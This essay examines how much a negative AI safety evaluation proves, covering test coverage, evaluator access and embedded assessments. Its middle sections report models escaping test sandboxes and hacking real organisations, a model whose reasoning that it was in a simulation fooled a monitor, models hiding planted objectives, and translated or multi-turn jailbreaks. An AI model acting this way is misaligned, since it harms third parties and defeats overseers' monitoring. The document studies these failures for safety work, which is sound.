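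In an earlier example, a clean result from a test with 90% sensitivity cut the probability of a dangerous capability from 20% to 2.4%. If the capability would appear in only one of two equally likely settings, and the evaluators tested only one of them, the evaluation's overall sensitivity is 45%. A clean result then leaves a 12% chance that the capability is present.

Searchers weight each part of the valley by how likely the hiker is to be there, since the tenth nearest the path might carry half the probability. AI evaluators also need to weight the cases they test, and the right weights depend on the claim. For a claim about how often a model fails in ordinary use, each kind of request should count in proportion to how often people make it. That weighting is wrong for a claim about deliberate misuse, because attackers look for requests that work and, unlike a lost hiker, will move to wherever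 no one has looked. Closing off 90% of the routes to a harmful answer may therefore remove much less than 90% of the risk.

### Coverage of a program's code

Software engineers can measure test coverage against the program's own code. The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is stricter, since full coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

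Suppose an aircraft's software should allow reverse thrust only if at least one of the two main wheels is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

| Test | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Lever pulled | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
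| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left wheel, and the outcome changes. The same is true of tests 2 and 3 for the right wheel, and of tests 1 and 4 for the lever. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full branch coverage, even though the lever and the right wheel stay the same in both.

DO-178C (2011), the main standard for software on civil aircraft, bases its requirements on how bad a failure would be. At the highest level, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, engineers need full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage (decision coverage is close to branch coverage). The next level down drops MC/DC, and the one below that requires only statement coverage. Engineers write the tests from the software's requirements, not from its code, and then measure which parts of the code the tests reached. They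 have to account for every gap, which may be there because they forgot a test, the requirements are incomplete or the code serves no purpose.

Full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one wheel" instead of "at least one wheel". The faulty program passes all four tests, with full MC/DC, but blocks reverse thrust in a normal landing with both wheels down. Code coverage also can't expose a missing check. If the software should have checked the aircraft's speed, but neither the requirements nor the code mention speed, there is no untested line to notice.

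In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes tested how well coverage predicts the quality of a set of tests. They generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small faults in the programs and counted how many faults each set caught. Among sets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the number of faults caught, and stricter measures of coverage predicted that number no better than simple ones. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding the parts of a program that need more testing, but is a poor target for test quality. This fits the searchers' formula, in which reaching an area and detecting the target there are separate factors.

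### Combinations of settings

A program may handle each setting correctly on its own and fail only when two or three particular settings coincide. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each reported failure in several kinds of software. In medical devices, a single condition was enough for 66% of the failures, and one or two were enough for 97%. In a web browser, the figures were 29% and 76%. None of the failures needed more than six conditions.

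Combinatorial testing takes advantage of this. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, but Kuhn and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology show that 13 well-chosen tests include every setting of any three switches. If every failure depends on at most three switches, those 13 tests will trigger all of them.

AI evaluators could vary the language of a request, the length of the conversation, the model's tools and other dimensions of a test. With eight dimensions and five options for each, there are 390,625 combinations. But there are only 700 pairs of options from different dimensions, and a few dozen test configurations can include every pair. Running 300 trials in each of 40 configurations would take 12,000 trials, compared with about 117 million for all the combinations.

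But Kuhn's figures come from conventional software, and language model failures may depend on more conditions at once. Some conditions are also hard to reduce to a few fixed values. Wording is the clearest example. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary paraphrase can make a harmful answer far more likely.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Even when nobody can list all the cases, the pattern of discoveries gives some idea of how much is left. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If n observations include f kinds of thing that appeared exactly once, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

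f / n

A birdwatcher who has recorded 1,000 birds, with five species seen only once, has about a 0.5% chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded. If she has seen every species on her list many times, she has probably seen nearly all the species she is likely to meet in that area.

In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this to fuzzing, in which engineers feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and record any crashes. Böhme treats each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. If a million inputs have produced ten paths that each appeared only once, about 1 in 100,000 further inputs will take a path that nobody has seen. The engineers then know roughly how much unexplored behaviour remains, which they could not learn from the number of crashes.

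A red team could do the same with kinds of failure. Suppose 2,000 test conversations reveal 12 kinds of failure, six of which appear only once. About 0.3% of further conversations would then involve a kind of failure the team has not seen. If real conversations were like the test ones, and there were ten million a day, about 30,000 of them would involve such a failure.

The estimate covers only failures that the same search method would eventually find. If all the testers write in English, it provides no information about failures in Zulu. It also depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. It assumes that every observation comes from the same source, but many fuzzers concentrate on inputs that resemble earlier successes. Böhme and colleagues called the resulting error adaptive bias in 2021. The same problem arises with human red teamers, who also follow up what works.

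Evaluators can also estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered by comparing two independent searches, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one red team finds 20 kinds of failure, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the kinds the first team found. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, there are about 30 in total, since it found 15. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy failures, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

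### The missing denominator for AI systems

The cases that matter for an AI system vary along at least eight dimensions:

- the threat pathway, such as helping someone make a weapon or sabotaging the developer's own research;
- the kind of request, from a direct question to a harmful task disguised as fiction;
- the language;
- the length of the conversation or, for an agent, the number of steps it takes;
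- the tools and scaffolding;
- the version of the model;
- whether the safeguards are on or off;
- the deployment setting, including who uses the model and which real systems it can reach.

For most items on this list, evaluators have not agreed on a total against which to measure coverage. One reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) can receive 10^100 different inputs that are only twenty tokens long. Any test covers practically none of them, so evaluators have to count kinds of input instead, and they can divide inputs into kinds in endless ways.

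Statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run, doesn't show that enough cases were examined, because a language model runs largely the same code whatever the prompt. One harmless question may be enough for nearly full coverage. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed an alternative, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects in the networks they studied.

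The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a 2025 conference with more than 100 participants, treats the problem as unsolved. In it, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write that good standardised assessments are hard to develop because benchmarks don't capture real-world complexity. They class quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research.

In the meantime, evaluators use partial denominators, such as a list of threat pathways. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses specific pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, and one of its numbered claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The report's overall conclusion depends on this claim about coverage. If the list omits a pathway, thorough work on the others provides little reassurance about the missing one.

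System cards provide a broader but looser list. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports separate evaluations of safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, safety when the model acts as an agent, and alignment. A developer's written rules for how its model should behave can also be used as a list, because evaluators can divide them into testable statements and count how many they have tested.

Other organisations assemble a fixed set of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The company points to recent incidents in which models pursued a goal persistently and caused harm along the way. The index, which Artificial Analysis calls a first step, measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering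 harmless ones, not whether it behaves as the models in those incidents did.

Among these denominators, only records of real use come with natural weights, since a random sample of them contains each kind of request about as often as users make it. But they cover only what people have done so far, mostly with earlier models. The other lists contain only what somebody thought of, so a developer can complete one and still miss something important, like the engineer whose requirements never mentioned speed.

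### How far tests differ from real use

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, both in wording (0.18 against 0.057) and in meaning (0.19 against 0.055). The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so adding HarmBench to AdvBench does not bring the test much closer to ordinary use.

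A clean result on one set of inputs doesn't show how often a model will fail on another. Suppose a model fails on every request of a certain kind, and that kind is absent from the test but makes up most of real use. The model will pass the test and still fail most of the time in use. To rule this out, a developer needs some reason to think the test inputs resemble the real ones in the ways that affect whether the model fails.

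Kaur acknowledges that the comparison shows a difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not whether a model would fail more often on one than on the other. The real queries represent ordinary use, while AdvBench's designers were trying to represent attacks. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against, and would give building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks. The similarity measure is also limited, because questions on any specialised subject, such as tax law, would resemble one another more than they resembled general conversation.

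The evidence about language is more direct. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated AdvBench's 520 requests into several languages for which models have little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but for 79% of the requests it gave a harmful answer to at least one translation. Evaluators who used only English could have run many more prompts and still reported a very low failure rate.

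Conversation length can also change the result. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) describes a safety evaluation as essentially asking whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input". If that input is a single message, the result covers only first replies. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model may handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, through questions that may each look harmless alone.

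Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, so that each message can respond to the last answer. It also recommends failing the model under test if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate. Under this rule, if each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, the model would fail 18% of 20-reply conversations.

Cisco tested 15 models from five companies with single-message attacks and with attacks that could adapt over a conversation. Depending on the model, the single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, and the adaptive attacks between 8% and 88%. The models also ranked differently on the two tests. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73% in conversations, while the rates against all three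 Amazon models fell. Conversations therefore don't always raise the success rate, and neither test can replace the other.

A single setting also made a large difference in Cisco's tests. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks in conversations by more than 40 percentage points. The exact rates are uncertain because Cisco ran only about 95 conversations per model, and newer models have since replaced many of those it tested. But a 40-point gap is too large to be due to chance in samples of that size.

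Outside testers can also find failures that developers' safeguards were meant to prevent. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of four popular chatbots in covert tests in spring 2026. However, the office agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

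On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. These incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

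Anthropic had found 141,006 runs with possible internet access, but a reader could easily have taken that number for the total. In September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look through the records, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest incidents in the July post were from April.

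The first review missed the January incident mainly because of poor coverage, not poor sensitivity, since Anthropic found the incident once it scanned the right transcripts. The July results also contained a hint that the search was unfinished. Two of the three incidents appeared in only one run each, so the Good-Turing estimate would have put the chance that the next such run belonged to an unknown incident at 2 in 6. This figure is very rough because there were only six runs, four of them nearly the same, but it is far from zero.

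Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of helper agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in a second scan. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

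This is a much stronger negative result than the first, because the denominator no longer depends on a judgement about which runs had internet access. However, about 472 million transcripts never reached the second scan, so the search would have missed a break-in that left none of the signs the first scan looked for. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful positive control, but four successes out of four only establish a sensitivity of at least 47% at 95% confidence. The scan's designers also knew about those four incidents beforehand.

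The automated reviewer may have missed some cases too. In a separate test, Anthropic ran one of its monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search did catch this incident, but a reviewer that accepts a model's own account of events could miss others like it. Anthropic's assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, so there are more than four known cases.

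The incidents also revealed a gap in the tests Anthropic runs before release. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built such exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. Earlier tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe, even though it was common under these conditions.

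Anthropic advises caution about the 82% figure because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour, and the company doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. The models were also correct when they concluded that they were in a simulation. Even so, the results show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of scenario. Anthropic built two other scenarios, one in which the model could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, and one based on the Hugging Face attack.

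| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

An evaluator who had tried Mythos 5.1 only in the second and third scenarios would have seen no misbehaviour. Anthropic has since added the hacking exercise to its pre-release tests, and is adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents. It still expects gaps, because the space of conditions in which a model might misbehave is "vast".

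### When a result expires

Evaluators test one version of a model with particular settings, tools and safeguards, all of which developers keep changing. When engineers change conventional software, they can trace which parts of the program the change affects and retest those. Further training of a model, however, can alter parameters that every answer depends on, so in principle it invalidates every earlier negative result about the model unless the developer can show that the relevant behaviour has stayed the same.

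Showing that enough cases were examined is difficult, as Anthropic discovered with Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks in which only accepting failure earns a reward, and another version without them. Alignment tests at the time scored the second version slightly worse, but within the variation that Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable. The tests had not covered the behaviour on which the versions differed most visibly, which was biased reasoning, where a model explains away evidence that it should stop. Anthropic built a test for this after the incidents. On a scale where 10 is worst, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1 on average, and a version trained with more of the boundary tasks scored 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving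 the tasks out a mistake.

Other changes void only some results. If a developer gives a model better tools, an earlier finding that it couldn't do a task without them is now only weak evidence that it can't do the task. Loosening a safeguard voids tests of the model and safeguards together, but not tests of the model alone. Offering the same model to a new group of users doesn't affect findings about its abilities, but it voids an estimate of how often the model fails, because the new users will make different requests.

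A result can also become outdated even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers discover new techniques and outsiders build better scaffolding. A benchmark becomes a weaker test if its questions leak into later models' training data, since those models may pass by recognising the questions. A negative result therefore needs a date as well as a model version.

Developers often argue that a new model is similar enough to an old one for the old results to still apply, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. The argument is stronger for a small update than for a much larger model. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

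A developer can check how closely a new version of a model resembles the old one by rerunning a random sample of the old tests on it. If 300 tests all give the same verdict as before, then by the rule of three the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the old verdicts have changed. But the update may have added abilities that the old tests don't measure.

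## What evaluators must be able to see and do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly making weapons, and it words its conclusions according to what its inspectors could examine. In its Safeguards Statement for 2023, the agency concluded for more than 70 countries that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For many others, it concluded only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

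### Declared material and all material

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where it is. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's accounts, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. For plutonium, they aim to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. If they find nothing missing, that is good evidence that the country has not diverted that much of its declared plutonium, but almost no evidence about plutonium it never declared.

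Nuclear inspections in Iraq exposed this gap. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and found no sign that Iraq had diverted its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors did not visit, so counting the declared fuel more often would not have revealed it.

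The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for countries with both agreements in force, and only after it has assessed everything it knows about the country and found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Dozens of countries have granted this access but still receive the narrower conclusion, because the IAEA has not finished that assessment.

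Like the early inspectors at Tuwaitha, outside evaluators of AI models often see only what they are shown. The developer gives them one version of a model, usually the one it is about to release, and a clean result covers only that version. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before any release.

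### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box evaluators can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box evaluators can see everything, including internal activity, and can train the model further.

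Deeper access can make a test far more sensitive. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Black-box evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Grey-box evaluators who have the text of the answer can instead calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities. White-box evaluators can also train the model further. In one of the experiments on planted skills, only further training recovered a hidden programming ability.

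Even black-box evaluators can have an advantage over users if the developer gives them a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argues that evaluators should have somewhat deeper access than users will.

The information given to evaluators can include details of the training data, safeguards, deployment settings and the developer's own test results. Evaluators can use those results to see which areas the developer has neglected.

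Evaluators often have little time. Evaluation periods before release range from none to more than 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is plenty of time to run a benchmark of 520 prompts, but it leaves little time to design a new test, discover that the model misunderstood it, fix it and run it again.

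Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table's last column is an inference from what each level lets evaluators do. It assumes evaluators have enough time and use the access well.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable | Strongest negative claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | Users with similar access, skill and patience probably won't get the model to do this |
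| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | Users with better tools probably won't either, including where the developer suspected a weakness |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Someone who stole the model and trained it further probably couldn't get it to do this |

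The third column sets a demanding standard for negative results. If a developer releases a model because evaluators found nothing, the release depends on the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for such cases, among others. A week of black-box testing falls far short of AL3.

Even white-box access to a model does not show evaluators how the developer uses it. They could study a full copy of the model's parameters for a year without learning that the developer's own staff run the model with monitoring switched off.

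### When access changed the finding

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which teams with different access investigated the same model. The researchers first trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit quirks in reward models, the systems developers often use to score a model's answers during training. They taught it a list of these quirks, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit them. The model learned to exploit even quirks it had not practised, and it did not reveal the objective when asked.

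Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what to look for. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send requests and read the answers, and did not find the objective. If that team had been the only evaluator, its report would have been a false negative.

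The experiment is suggestive but small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Three successes out of three show only that sensitivity was at least 37%, at 95% confidence. The successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The data may have been unusually revealing, since the researchers had planted the objective partly by training the model on documents about the quirks. A model that developed an objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

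*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger follow-up, though not a replication, with 56 models that have planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as a secret political loyalty, and do not disclose them when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools worked well on their own but did not help the agent reach the right answer. Planted behaviours were easier to find in models trained on documents about them than in models trained on examples of them, which supports the worry about the earlier experiment.

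The two studies are compatible. The first used teams of expert researchers who had the training data, while the second used an AI agent that may not have known how to interpret what it saw inside a model. Together they suggest that deeper access makes an evaluation more sensitive only if the evaluators can use that access.

### What the rules require

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of outside evaluators. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It makes sense to tie the required access to the claim being tested, since testing whether a chatbot refuses a request takes less access than testing whether it has a hidden objective. But someone still has to decide what access is sufficient,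 and the developer controls that access.

Independence matters because a compromised evaluator could find nothing for reasons unrelated to the model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to search less thoroughly or describe a finding more gently, and either would make a clean report more likely when the model is dangerous.

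The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues say "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a developer could in some cases meet the Code by giving evaluators only black-box access and minimal information. They expect the standards to change. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks.

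The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than the Code gives private evaluators. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements to an implementing regulation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

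*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit deserves. The access levels concern evaluations of a model, while the assurance levels cover the whole company, including its security, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. They make fewer assumptions at the higher levels.

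| Level | Status in January 2026 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI | Auditors rely heavily on the company's information |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of the company |
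| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company |

AAL-4 is the closest equivalent to the IAEA's broader conclusion, because it is the only level at which auditors can rule out that the company hid something important. At lower levels, a negative finding still depends partly on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest levels need technical and organisational advances, and they recommend early pilots at the leading companies.

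### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Regulators of banks, meat plants and nuclear power stations already work on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that embedding evaluators is the best way to assess risks that depend on a developer's internal systems, such as whether its monitors catch misbehaving agents.

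A few small assessments had taken place by then. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. These were faults in the systems around the model, so remote tests of the model could not have found them.

Access at OpenAI that summer was more restricted. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to analyse that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring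 system in pilot review* that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had.

Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluations must meet to be credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to use several evaluation organisations, which should control their own reports and be open about their access. The evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

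Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The letter does not rule out direct payment, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. The joint business group is harder to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund themselves.

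OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has a different task:

- **Apollo** has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
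- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitors.
- **Transluce** has six weeks, from early December, to assess the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

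OpenAI is offering assessors much more access than outsiders usually get. Depending on their task, they may receive source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and discussions with researchers, according to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But this is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

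Some of the limits on Apollo's work with OpenAI resemble those on the IAEA's early inspectors. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

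Access to staff is restricted too. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

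Restrictions on publication can also make a clean report worthless as evidence. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore contain no findings of deception in them whether or not Transluce discovers any, so the absence of such findings has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the public. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so it may have good evidence of absence that outsiders lack.

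Apollo faces a milder version of this problem. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo's terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will know that information is missing.

### Leaks, trade secrets and staff time

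Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Evaluators who can train a model further or study its safety filters may learn how to defeat the filters, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because someone who collects enough of a model's word probabilities can work out details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Soni and Mehraj report that AI companies worry about this when outsiders work on site.

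Companies can reduce much of the risk without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest an interface that lets evaluators run white-box tests without holding the model's parameters. Companies can also use accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and confidentiality agreements. In work on embedded assessments, Charnock and his co-authors also suggest vetting and cooling-off periods, during which evaluators may not join a competitor. Working on site makes some of this easier. In the summer pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

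Developers also have to spend staff time preparing accounts, answering questions and checking reports. Standard contracts and a single staff coordinator would reduce this work. Longer evaluations could still delay a release, though, and no safeguard removes that risk entirely.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, and point out that companies already allow outside assessments that no law requires. These assessments are only weak evidence, because companies have mostly given shallow access. Nuclear inspection is a better precedent. The Additional Protocol allows countries to manage inspectors' access to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons, but inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

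Applied to AI, that condition would distinguish safeguards that protect secrets from those that weaken the evidence. Making evaluators use the company's laptops hinders them little, but letting the company choose which employees they meet could hide what they came to find. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give embedded evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason.

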